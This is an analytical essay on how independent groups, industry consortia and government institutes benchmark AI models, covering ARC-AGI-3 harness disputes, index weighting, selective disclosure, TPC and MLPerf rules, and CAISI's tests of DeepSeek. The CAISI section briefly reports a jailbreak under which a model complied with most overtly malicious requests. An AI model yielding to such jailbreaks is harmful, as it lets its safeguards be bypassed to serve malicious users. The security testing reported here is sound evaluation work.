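METR needed each company's consent to publish that company's non-public evidence. A group that tests only models already on sale can avoid this problem by buying access like any other customer. It can then run the same test on every company's model and publish the poor results along with the good ones. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, does this with a hard test of its own, and Artificial Analysis, a company, combines nine tests into one score.

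### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests how well a model learns something new. The model plays small puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the model can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, so the player can learn how the game works, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, so knowledge of language or culture should not help.

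A model's score depends on both whether it finishes each level and how many actions it uses. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A model scores 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a model can reason at any length before each move without losing credit, but trying things at random lowers its score.

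A score of 100% is harder for a typical person to reach than the word "baseline" suggests, even though ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester scored 48%. Someone who is slow on a few levels cannot reach 100%, however quick they are on the others, and anyone who gives up on a level loses the credit for it.

Anyone can download 25 public games and test a model on them. For official scores, ARC Prize runs the models itself on a "semi-private" set that it does not publish. To test closed models, it has to send the questions to their developers, as Epoch does with FrontierMath. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on an earlier competition, says that ARC Prize reports record scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk of contamination. If a model does not finish the test, ARC Prize counts the remaining tasks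 as wrong, according to the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

These rules did not fully protect the two earlier versions of the test, in which the model had to work out how one colored grid turns into another. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model matched numbers to the right colors in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the color code nor the name of the test. ARC Prize suspects that companies had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of similar puzzles. The secret puzzles resembled the public ones, so practice on the public kind helped with the secret kind. An outside group can therefore run a secret test honestly and still report scores raised by special preparation.

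### What the model is allowed to remember

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI blamed ARC Prize's test setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarize old material. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

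ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder. But the same setup can still suit some models better than others. A month earlier, in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had announced a change to its standard prompt because GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, were replying with an action but no visible reasoning. If the software saves only a model's visible output, a model whose reasoning is mostly hidden is at a disadvantage.

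Zeng and colleagues went much further than OpenAI. Their software, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a pair of Claude models scored 99%. Zeng and colleagues ran these tests themselves. When a game scored below 80, they ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, which biases the scores upward. Still, most of the rise from 13% to 95% probably came from the software rather than the reruns.

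In September ARC Prize began reporting two official scores. In the standard setup, all models get the same simple interface and can carry forward only the notes they write. The "Provider Adapter" setup lets a model use memory features its maker designed. OpenAI's models can then keep their private reasoning and summarize long conversations, the two settings OpenAI had asked for.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's score can depend on the test setup. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. Running the whole test cost about $26,000 for the best standard score and about $19,000 for the best adapted score.

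ARC Prize published both results on the day Astra launched, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test with 99.9%. An independent tester could publish the lower score but could not make the company quote it. A reader who compared 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% would also have overestimated the progress between the two models, because Astra's standard score was 62.7%.

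### Who led in November 2026

Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) includes ARC Prize's results for it, and Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) covers Anthropic's rival model.

| ARC-AGI-3, November 2026 | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
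| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 70.3% | 100% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | 79% | Does not apply |

The standard scores measure how well each model learns when both get the same simple tools and must choose what to write down. Fable leads by 8.7 points. This comparison is more relevant for a customer who plans to run several companies' models in one simple program.

Astra scored 100% with OpenAI's memory features, which let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. That score is a better guide for people who will use the model through OpenAI's own products. But it can't be fairly compared with Fable's 79%, because Fable was tested without Anthropic's equivalent features. A fair comparison of what customers get would need a Fable score with those features turned on.

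Such a score might well be close to 100% too. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its setup, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands presumably used the public games, since outsiders don't have the others. So Fable leads on the standard setup, and Astra leads if each company is judged by its highest official score. If each could use its best software, the two might be tied and the test would be saturated.

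ARC Prize defends the standard setup partly by arguing that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A buyer needn't share this view of what general intelligence requires. But the standard score is the better of the two for ranking companies, because every company faces the same conditions, which none of them chose.

Neither score measures how pleasant or reliable a model is to work with. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Astra used 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the public games, and that one early tester called the launch the worst in OpenAI's history. Mowshowitz found that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. ARC-AGI-3 does make a model discover an unstated goal, but that goal is fixed and the program can detect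 when the player has reached it. A person's request may have no fixed goal, and a program may be unable to check whether it has been met.

### Nine tests in one score

Artificial Analysis tries to test models more broadly. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives the weights for version 5.0.

| Category (25% each) | Test | Weight |
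|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge work** | AA-Briefcase: office projects that end in finished files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA: routine tasks in business software | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf: questions about long documents | 5% |
| **Coding** | FrontierCode 2.0: changes to real software projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0: tasks done by typing commands | 10% |
| **Science** | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1: scientific research tasks done the same way | 15% |
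| | CritPt v2: hard physics problems | 10% |
| **General** | AA-Omniscience: factual questions | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond: difficult questions on reasoning and knowledge | 10% |

Two-thirds of AA-Omniscience's weight goes to the share of questions the model gets right, and the other third rewards declining to answer over giving a wrong answer.

Tests with private material make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for companies to train their models on it. One of these tests, FrontierCode, accounts for 15% of the score. Cognition, which competes with the ranked companies, chose its tasks.

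Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's index uses none of the three most popular benchmarks from the 2025 launches. Companies stayed on SWE-bench Verified because each would benefit from switching only if the others switched too. Artificial Analysis could drop the old benchmarks without waiting for the companies to agree, because it runs each new test on all the models itself. It still has to find a better test, and Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that people know much more about raising scores than about creating meaningful benchmarks for the best models.

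### How the weights can change the order

Weighting the four categories equally is easy to understand, but it is still a choice. Suppose models X and Y have the following invented scores.

| | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index, 25% each | Index, coding 40% and others 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 60 | 52 | 70 | 62 | **61.0** | 59.2 |
| **Y** | 61 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 60.5 | **60.8** |

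X is half a point ahead under the current weights, but Y takes the lead if coding counts for more than about 29% and the other three categories share the rest equally. A software company would have good reason to prefer the heavier coding weight, and a chemistry laboratory might legitimately give science 40%, which would put X almost 3 points ahead.

Changing the weights is less likely to change the ranking when the gap between models is large. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the index and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Sol was slightly better at declining to answer instead of guessing, with a guessing rate of 55% against Astra's 59%. A law firm might want to give this measure far more than its 5% weight, but if the firm reduced all the other weights in proportion, Sol would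 overtake Astra only once the weight passed about 58%.

Most of the leading models are closer together than those two. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59. Fable 5.2 came first at its maximum setting, but Mowshowitz notes that it scored 62 at the next setting down, level with Astra. Several of the tests have few tasks. CritPt has 40, Terminal-Bench has 66 and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70. If all nine tests marked each task right or wrong, and a model got about half the tasks right, the choice of tasks alone would give its index a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The margin on the gap between two models may be smaller, because both are tested on the same tasks, but a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that one model is better.

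### Who pays Artificial Analysis, and who quotes it

Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to its data and runs private tests for paying customers, who can include the companies it ranks. It also worked with Google DeepMind, whose models it ranks, to launch a new test of office work in November 2026. Arena has much the same conflict of interest. Publishing the weight of each test makes it harder for Artificial Analysis to favor a customer by adjusting one score, but it could still do so when it chooses the tests and weights for the next version.

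OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6.2 shows how a company can use independent results. According to Mowshowitz, its graphs included the Intelligence Index, another test run by Artificial Analysis, and an index from Vals AI, a second testing company. OpenAI plotted the scores against cost, and its models reached most levels far more cheaply than Anthropic's. On highest score alone, OpenAI's models were not clearly ahead on most of the graphs.

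Cost matters to customers, and Artificial Analysis agrees that OpenAI's models offered the best score at most price levels. But the graphs that Mowshowitz lists do not include the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, on which Astra had not improved and Sol had dropped by 3 points. OpenAI chose which results to show, though it did not run these tests or alter any scores.

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also benefited from an exclusion on at least one leaderboard. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Fable by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI pointed out that Fable's result left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. Whether those tasks should count against Fable depends on whether the customer is buying the model or the whole service, so the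 tester again has to make a choice that affects the ranking.

### Epoch AI and Vals AI

Epoch AI and Vals AI also publish combined scores. Epoch supplements its philanthropic funding with paid work for AI companies, as it did with FrontierMath. Vals works with some of the companies it tests. Its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* announces that four search providers have joined as "partners" on an index that ranks their products. The partnership does not show that the four paid for a place, but it gives them closer contact with Vals than their rivals have. Vals runs the index itself on private tasks, with the same model and settings throughout, so that only the search tool differs.

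Vals says it runs all its own evaluations. Epoch has also rerun companies' models, and its lower score for o3 showed why that is useful. For a closed model, both groups can still test only the version the company provides.

The Vals Index and the Epoch Capabilities Index ranked the same two models differently in autumn 2026. On the Vals Index, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.83% and GPT-6 Astra 63.13%. On the Epoch index, Astra led 166 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Lee also calculated an index from software engineering tests alone, on which Fable led 167 to 164. Both overall rankings could be correct, because Vals focuses on commercially valuable work such as finance and software, while Astra did best on Epoch's mathematics tests.

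A model can also rank high without being good enough for a job. Epoch tested six models, including the two at the top of its own index, on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Several scoreboards or one

Critics can fairly object that independent scoreboards don't solve the problem of selective disclosure, because when there are several, a company can quote the one it wins. Suppose two companies' models are equally good and chance decides which one leads each scoreboard. With three scoreboards, there is a 75% chance that each company comes first on at least one, and with five, the chance is 94%. Both companies could then truthfully announce that an independent tester had ranked their model ahead of the other.

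But a single scoreboard can be wrong without anyone noticing. ARC Prize's first setup held back OpenAI's models, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro while companies were still using it. If three scoreboards each have a 20% chance of putting two models in the wrong order, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. The benefit is smaller if the scoreboards share tests, since a fault in a shared test will affect them all.

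The second argument seems stronger to me, provided that people look beyond the launch post. A journalist can find an independent score in a few minutes, whereas outsiders can't look up a result that a company has kept to itself. Scores on the Vals Index, ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and the Coding Agent Index all remained public after OpenAI chose what to quote. Several scoreboards make it harder to name a single winner, but there may not be one if the models are good at different things.

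This defense assumes that readers know which scoreboards are worth their attention, but there is little evidence about whether they do. In November 2026 Chris Barber surveyed 56 people in AI about which evaluations they trust. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and Barber's sampling was too weak for the answers to represent the field.

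## Database and chip benchmarks: industries that agreed on common rules

ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis test AI models without needing the developers' agreement. Rival makers of database systems, and later of AI chips, instead jointly wrote rules for comparing their products, ran the tests themselves and let competitors look for mistakes.

### A test without a referee

In the early 1980s, banks and shops began to let clerks and customers update a central database directly, for example from a cash machine. Vendors competed over how many transactions per second their systems could handle. Many backed up their claims with TP1, a test from IBM. The test inflated results by leaving out the network and the people at the terminals, and nobody supervised how vendors ran it. Shanley (1998) recalls in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* that vendors were frustrated because they felt their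 rivals' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

Jim Gray, a database researcher at the computer maker Tandem, circulated a proposal for a better test, and about 25 people added to it. Datamation magazine published it on April 1, 1985, under the pseudonym "Anon Et Al". Gray (1999), in *Benchmarking Database Systems A Systematic Approach*, explains that the pseudonym meant the contributors didn't need approval from lawyers at AT&T, DEC, Xerox, IBM and Tandem.

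The test, called DebitCredit, imitates a bank teller's work. According to TigerBeetle's *Rediscovering Transaction Processing From History and First Principles* (2024), the system reads a short message from a terminal, changes the balance of a randomly chosen account, records the change in a history file, updates the totals for the teller and the branch, and sends a reply. At least 95% of transactions had to finish in under a second. Vendors that claimed higher speeds had to run the test with more users and accounts. They also had to publish the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance, because they had often quoted only part of it.

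Analysts praised the proposal, but the claims got worse. Vendors announced DebitCredit results after dropping the requirements that slowed their systems down. Tandem tried to be more rigorous in 1987, when it reported 208 transactions per second. According to the TPC, the industry body that later took over the test, Gray had Tandem publish a full report and hire an independent auditor. Other vendors didn't have to do the same. The industry had a well-designed common test, but each company still gained by skipping its requirements, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

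### The Transaction Processing Performance Council

On August 10, 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first test, TPC-A, came out in November 1989 and closely followed DebitCredit, though it required only that 90% of transactions finish within two seconds. Every company had to publish its test data in a "full disclosure report".

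The price rule mattered because a vendor can always get more speed by using a bigger machine. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second at $25,500 per unit of speed, or about $840,000 for the system. The highest was 3,692 at $4,873, or about $18 million. A buyer who saw only the speeds would not have known that the second system cost 21 times as much. AI companies face a similar temptation to raise scores by using more computing, for example by having a model answer each question 64 times and taking a vote.

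As soon as vendors published reports, their rivals began complaining about them. The TPC had no procedure for handling the complaints, so it created one during 1990 and 1991. Anyone could challenge a result, a technical board investigated, and the full council voted on whether to remove it. In June 1991 the TPC also adopted rules for advertising, and it has fined companies for serious violations. At TPC-A's peak, 33 companies were publishing TPC results, and TPC-A drew about 300 results in all.

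These rules did not cover features built for the test. In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database only to raise its TPC-A scores. The firm said a typical customer wouldn't use the option. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, and Shanley concedes that the gap in them partly justified this defense.

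The TPC never ruled on Oracle's case, but in September 1993 it passed Clause 0.2, which bans any product, technology or pricing whose main purpose is to improve a TPC result without a matching real-world use. The clause took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the clause and had withdrawn all its results by October. The TPC also began to certify auditors, who had to approve every result before a company could publish it. Before then, a vendor could advertise a bad result for months while its rivals challenged it.

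The TPC notes that Kim Shanley's public relations firm administered the council, so this is an insider's history, but Shanley is frank about the test's limits. The top TPC-A speed rose 111-fold in about four years, and Shanley writes that real systems improved far less. Part of the rise came from vendors learning how to run the test.

### How MLPerf works

MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, has run a similar system for AI hardware and software since 2018. Its main tests, called MLPerf, measure speed. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of quality, and MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs a trained model.

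Training times vary by chance, so a company could look better by repeating a run until it got a fast one. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, each company must run a test a fixed number of times, discard the fastest and slowest results, and average the rest. The remaining error is roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for others. If a run needs unusually few passes through the data to reach the target, MLCommons adjusts the time to what would be normal.

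MLPerf has two main divisions. In the closed division, all companies use the same model and an equivalent method, so the results reflect their hardware and software. In the open division, they may try new model designs and training methods, according to Dell Technologies, a regular participant.

Under MLCommons's 2024 rules, all the companies in a round submit their code and results by the same Friday afternoon deadline. Half an hour later, each receives a summary of everyone's results. They then have a week to file objections, which must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. Every company has to review at least one other company's submission. A company whose submission breaks a rule must fix it, move to the open division or withdraw. MLCommons publishes all the results at once, about four weeks after the deadline.

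If the committee can't agree on an objection, each company that submitted results gets one vote, even on objections to its own entry. MLCommons defends this as a "balance of interests", since the company's competitors also vote. The committee can also waive an error that changes performance by less than 2%, which is smaller than the normal variation between runs.

MLCommons owns the MLPerf trademark, which lets it control how companies advertise their results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to label any result that has not gone through review as "unverified". A company may compare two results only if both come from the same test and scenario, and it must point out differences such as the number of chips. A company that breaks these rules has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons can publicly name violators and ban them from future rounds.

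NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, followed these terms in November 2026. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system did more than ten times as much work per watt as its predecessor "at the same response speed". A footnote discloses that the new system's result still awaited peer review. It also shows that the new system produced 41,414 tokens (pieces of text) per second on 101 kilowatts, while the old one produced 2,210 on 60 kilowatts. That is 410 tokens per second per kilowatt against 37, or 11 times as many, so the efficiency claim is correct. But "same response speed" meant that each user received at least 50 tokens per second, and it did not cover the wait before a reply began. The footnote shows that 90% of replies started within 4.7 seconds on the new system and within 2.3 seconds on the old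 one. Few AI launch announcements give readers enough data to find such a qualification.

### Who takes part, and who stays away

The June 2026 training round had 24 participants, who tested 95 different systems (MLCommons, 2026). The round a year earlier had 20, including AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, which was entering MLPerf Training for the first time (MLCommons, 2025). The inference rounds have not grown in the same way. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports a record 27 participants in September 2025. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports 24 in April 2026 and calls that a record, although it is lower than the September figure.

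Companies can choose which tests to enter, and NVIDIA's platform is usually the only one with results on all of them. In *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, taekim points out that Google entered its own chips in the April 2025 inference round but in neither of the next two. Google still took part in MLPerf's November 2026 training round, publishing ten results on a mix of its own newest chips and NVIDIA's (Google, 2026).

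AMD skipped the test based on DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, in April 2026 but told a reporter that it intended to enter later. It entered in September and came first. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian news report, adds that AMD used 512 chips, while NVIDIA's largest entry used 288. AMD's first place therefore doesn't show that its chips are faster. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) had complained in April that the companies' results were only partly comparable because each had chosen different configurations, models and scenarios.

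The rules also let a company withdraw some or all of its results in the third week of the review, after it has seen its rivals' scores. Competitors know what it withdrew but must keep the committee's business confidential. MLPerf therefore still allows selective disclosure, but in a more limited form. A company can hide a bad result, but it can't choose a different test setup or invent its own test. A missing result is also easy to notice, because everyone knows which tests were in the round. Reporters could ask AMD about its missing DeepSeek-R1 result in April, whereas a reader of an AI launch post has no list of the tests the company might have run.

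### When members write the rules

Companies that build and sell a product know best how to test it, but they also know which test would favor it. In 1990 a group of TPC members that sold servers and database software wanted a second test that left out the network and terminals. Opponents argued that this would artificially raise speeds and lower prices, and that buyers would confuse the two tests because both reported transactions per second. The group won, and the TPC published the test as TPC-B. The first TPC-B result was 103 transactions per second at $4,167 each, about a sixth of the price in the first TPC-A result. The two results came from different systems, so the comparison is rough, but the new test clearly allowed more flattering numbers. The TPC declared TPC-B obsolete in June 1995, according to MDWiki's *Transaction Processing Performance Council*.

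NVIDIA and AMD have both helped develop MLPerf Endpoints, a new test of how well a complete service handles users' requests. AMD says it helped define the workloads and rules. This is less worrying than if only one of the two companies had been involved, because each can object to rules that favor the other, but a smaller chip maker with an unusual design has less protection.

MLPerf's voting rule has a similar weakness. NVIDIA says 20 partner organizations, mostly companies that sell or rent out computers built with its chips, submitted results in November 2026. If about 25 organizations took part, those 20 would have had more than the two-thirds of votes needed to set aside the rules or exclude a submission. The partners do not all share NVIDIA's interests. Google, for example, makes competing chips. But the votes are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners have ever voted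 as a group.

A test can also direct a whole industry's effort toward the wrong thing. DeWitt and Levine write in *Not just correct, but correct and fast* that the contest DebitCredit started led to dramatic improvements in database speed. But according to Software Memories (2009), an industry analyst's blog, DeWitt also regretted the test's success, because it led companies to concentrate on simple transactions and neglect the complex queries that businesses use to make decisions. The TPC approved a test of such queries, TPC-D, in 1994, nine years after the DebitCredit article. By January 1998, TPC-D had only 28 official results, compared with 143 for TPC-C, the successor to TPC-A. Shanley attributes this partly to TPC-D's newness and partly to its cost and complexity.

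Members who have invested in a test may be slow to retire it. The TPC approved TPC-C in 1992, and a TPC web page from about 2019 still lists it as a current test. Keeping a test this long helps buyers compare new systems with old ones, but it also gives vendors decades to learn how to get a high score. MLCommons replaces its tests faster, but it kept one based on BERT, a 2018 language model, until the November 2025 training round, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025).

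### Could AI developers do the same?

Both consortia worked partly because competitors could check one another. A database company could read its rival's full disclosure report, and a chip company can read its rival's code. Similar rules would cover several of the disputes over AI scores.

| What an AI company did | The nearest consortium rule |
|---|---|
| **xAI charted its voted scores beside OpenAI's single-attempt score** | MLPerf allows comparisons only within the same test and scenario |
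| **OpenAI announced a score for o3 months before releasing a different version** | MLPerf marks a "preview" result as invalid if the product on sale doesn't later match it |
| **Meta entered a chat version of Llama 4 on Arena and released another** | TPC bans products made mainly to raise a test result |

AI developers could check most of this without revealing much. They would need to see the prompts, the model's answers, the number of attempts and the cost. They could not check for contamination without searching each other's training data, which are among their most valuable secrets.

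Clause 0.2 would also be hard to apply to training. Oracle's option was a separate feature that a customer could ignore. If an AI company trains its model on a million puzzles like those in a popular benchmark, the training changes the whole model and may make it better at other work too. A committee of competitors would have to decide whether raising the score was the main purpose.

The members of these consortia also more or less agreed on what to measure. The quarrel over TPC-B shows that the agreement was never complete, and that members reached it partly by arguing inside the TPC. But the dispute was over how to measure speed, and they all wanted faster systems. AI developers would have to agree on which abilities matter and how much, and each would favor the weighting that ranked its own model first.

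MLPerf avoids this problem by fixing the quality of the result. In the closed division, all entrants train the same model to the same standard and compete only on speed. But people choosing between frontier models want to compare quality, which MLPerf holds constant. An MLPerf-style consortium could more easily compare what different models cost to reach an agreed score, but its members would still have to agree on the test.

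Another advantage of speed tests is that they have no maximum score. A database company could go from 33 transactions per second to 3,692 and still have room to improve, because the test's imaginary bank grew with the system. Tests of AI models, however, saturate. Under MLCommons' 2024 rules, planning for a new test started 28 weeks before companies submitted results, and the review took another month. Over a similar length of time, the top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80%. A consortium working at MLCommons' pace could publish its first results on a test that was already nearly saturated.

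MLCommons has tried to speed up with Endpoints, which accepts results continuously instead of twice a year. CoreWeave (2026), which rents out computing power, cited a July 2026 result in which it led on output per chip among systems of one NVIDIA design. It had to note that MLCommons does not verify output per chip, which CoreWeave had calculated by dividing the system's speed by 68 chips. MLCommons can accept results quickly because the models in the test already exist and companies only have to run them. Writing hard new questions for a frontier model, and finding the faulty ones, takes much longer.

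Pressure from buyers kept the database benchmark system going. The analyst at Software Memories recalls advising companies to improve their TPC results because they would otherwise be at a severe competitive disadvantage. Vendors spent hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, on these tests, which they would hardly have done if customers had not cared. MLCommons wants buyers to create the same pressure for Endpoints. Its *Benchmark Suite Results* for that test suggests that buyers should ask for scores when seeking bids, and MLCommons (2026) has invited them to join its advisory council.

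Buyers of AI models have less reason to insist on a common test than database buyers did. A company that bought a database system in 1990 might pay a million dollars and keep it for years, so it needed a reliable comparison beforehand. A company that wants a chatbot can try two for almost nothing and switch later. This makes a formal comparison seem less urgent than it is, because a short trial can miss serious mistakes. A few large customers could change this by making a common test a condition of their contracts. They would probably have to choose the test themselves, since developers haven't agreed on one.

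### AILuminate

MLCommons has already tried to extend its approach from measuring speed to testing how AI models behave. Its safety group, which included academics, civil society organizations and industry experts, released a trial version of a safety test in April 2024 (AIwire, 2025). The next month, MLCommons agreed to develop common tests with AI Verify, a testing organization in Singapore. The result is AILuminate, which has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it covers.

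MLCommons runs the official safety test itself, so a company doesn't have to trust its competitors to test their own models honestly. It gives each model a grade in words, such as "Very Good", an example from its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*. Companies may publicize only official results, and they may not advertise a lead over a model that has only taken a different safety test.

Companies can first take an online practice test, which uses the same private program to judge answers as the official test. Practice helps a company find and fix real faults, but it could also help the company tune its model to the judging program, much as private testing on Arena can help a company tune a model to the voters. Nobody may publish a practice score, so an outside researcher who found that a model did badly on the practice test could not announce the result.

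Companies have made little visible use of AILuminate in launch announcements, where they compete for attention. It was not among the benchmarks Baack and colleagues counted in announcements from 2025, though companies may have reported it in model cards. MLCommons announces how many organizations take part in each MLPerf round, but there seems to be no comparable public count for AILuminate.

The grades may be part of the reason. If five models all earn "Very Good", no developer can claim to be ahead, whereas a chip maker can advertise a lead of a few percent. Coarse grades are sensible for a safety test, since they don't reward companies for chasing tiny differences. But because they are of little use in marketing, demand would have to come from customers who need to show that they chose a safe model. In September 2026 MLCommons listed a working group on financial services within its AI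 risk program. Banks are more likely than most customers to need such evidence, and they are large enough to demand it from their suppliers.

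## Government institutes and licensed verifiers: what the new laws would and would not compare

Unlike chip makers, AI developers have not agreed on a common test, but a government can compare their models without waiting for them to agree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published such a comparison on September 30, 2025. It ran three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

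### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. In security tests that used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

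That November, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the following April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) estimates that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The estimate is based on nine benchmarks, including these six.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking)** | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
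| **SWE-bench Verified (coding)** | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| **PortBench (coding, secret)** | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| **ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles, unpublished)** | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| **GPQA Diamond (science)** | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| **SMT 2025 (math)** | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Combined rating, all nine tests** | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The combined rating comes from a method that examiners use to compare students. The calculation is much like Arena's, except that it scores each model against tasks of varying difficulty instead of rival models. A gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

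The eight-month figure depends on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and math. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, but came within 6 points on every science and math test, so a chemistry laboratory would have seen little sign of a lag.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 had looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not pick them for their results, which rules out the kind of selection that can make random variation look like a lead.

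DeepSeek's V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-bench Verified and only 44% on the secret PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell just as far, from 73% to 41%. At least some of the drop must therefore come from the difference between the two tests, and the scores alone cannot show that DeepSeek prepared for the public one, for instance by training on it, more than American companies did.

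### Does CAISI favor American companies?

A Chinese company could reasonably doubt that CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed its own side. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and NIST describes it as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. When Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes CAISI, announced the first evaluation, he said that it showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

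Some of CAISI's choices support that doubt. It measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, but its announcement mentions no matching test for narratives that suit the US government. Its written summaries can also be less generous than its numbers. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, although the score on one of the two hacking tests had risen from 36.7% to 50.5%. (The other stayed at 40.0%.)

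The scores themselves look more trustworthy, partly because CAISI has published results that favor Chinese models. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one math test, by 93.1% to 91.8%. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA Diamond to make sure that a faulty setup was not holding the model back, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to rig the comparison.

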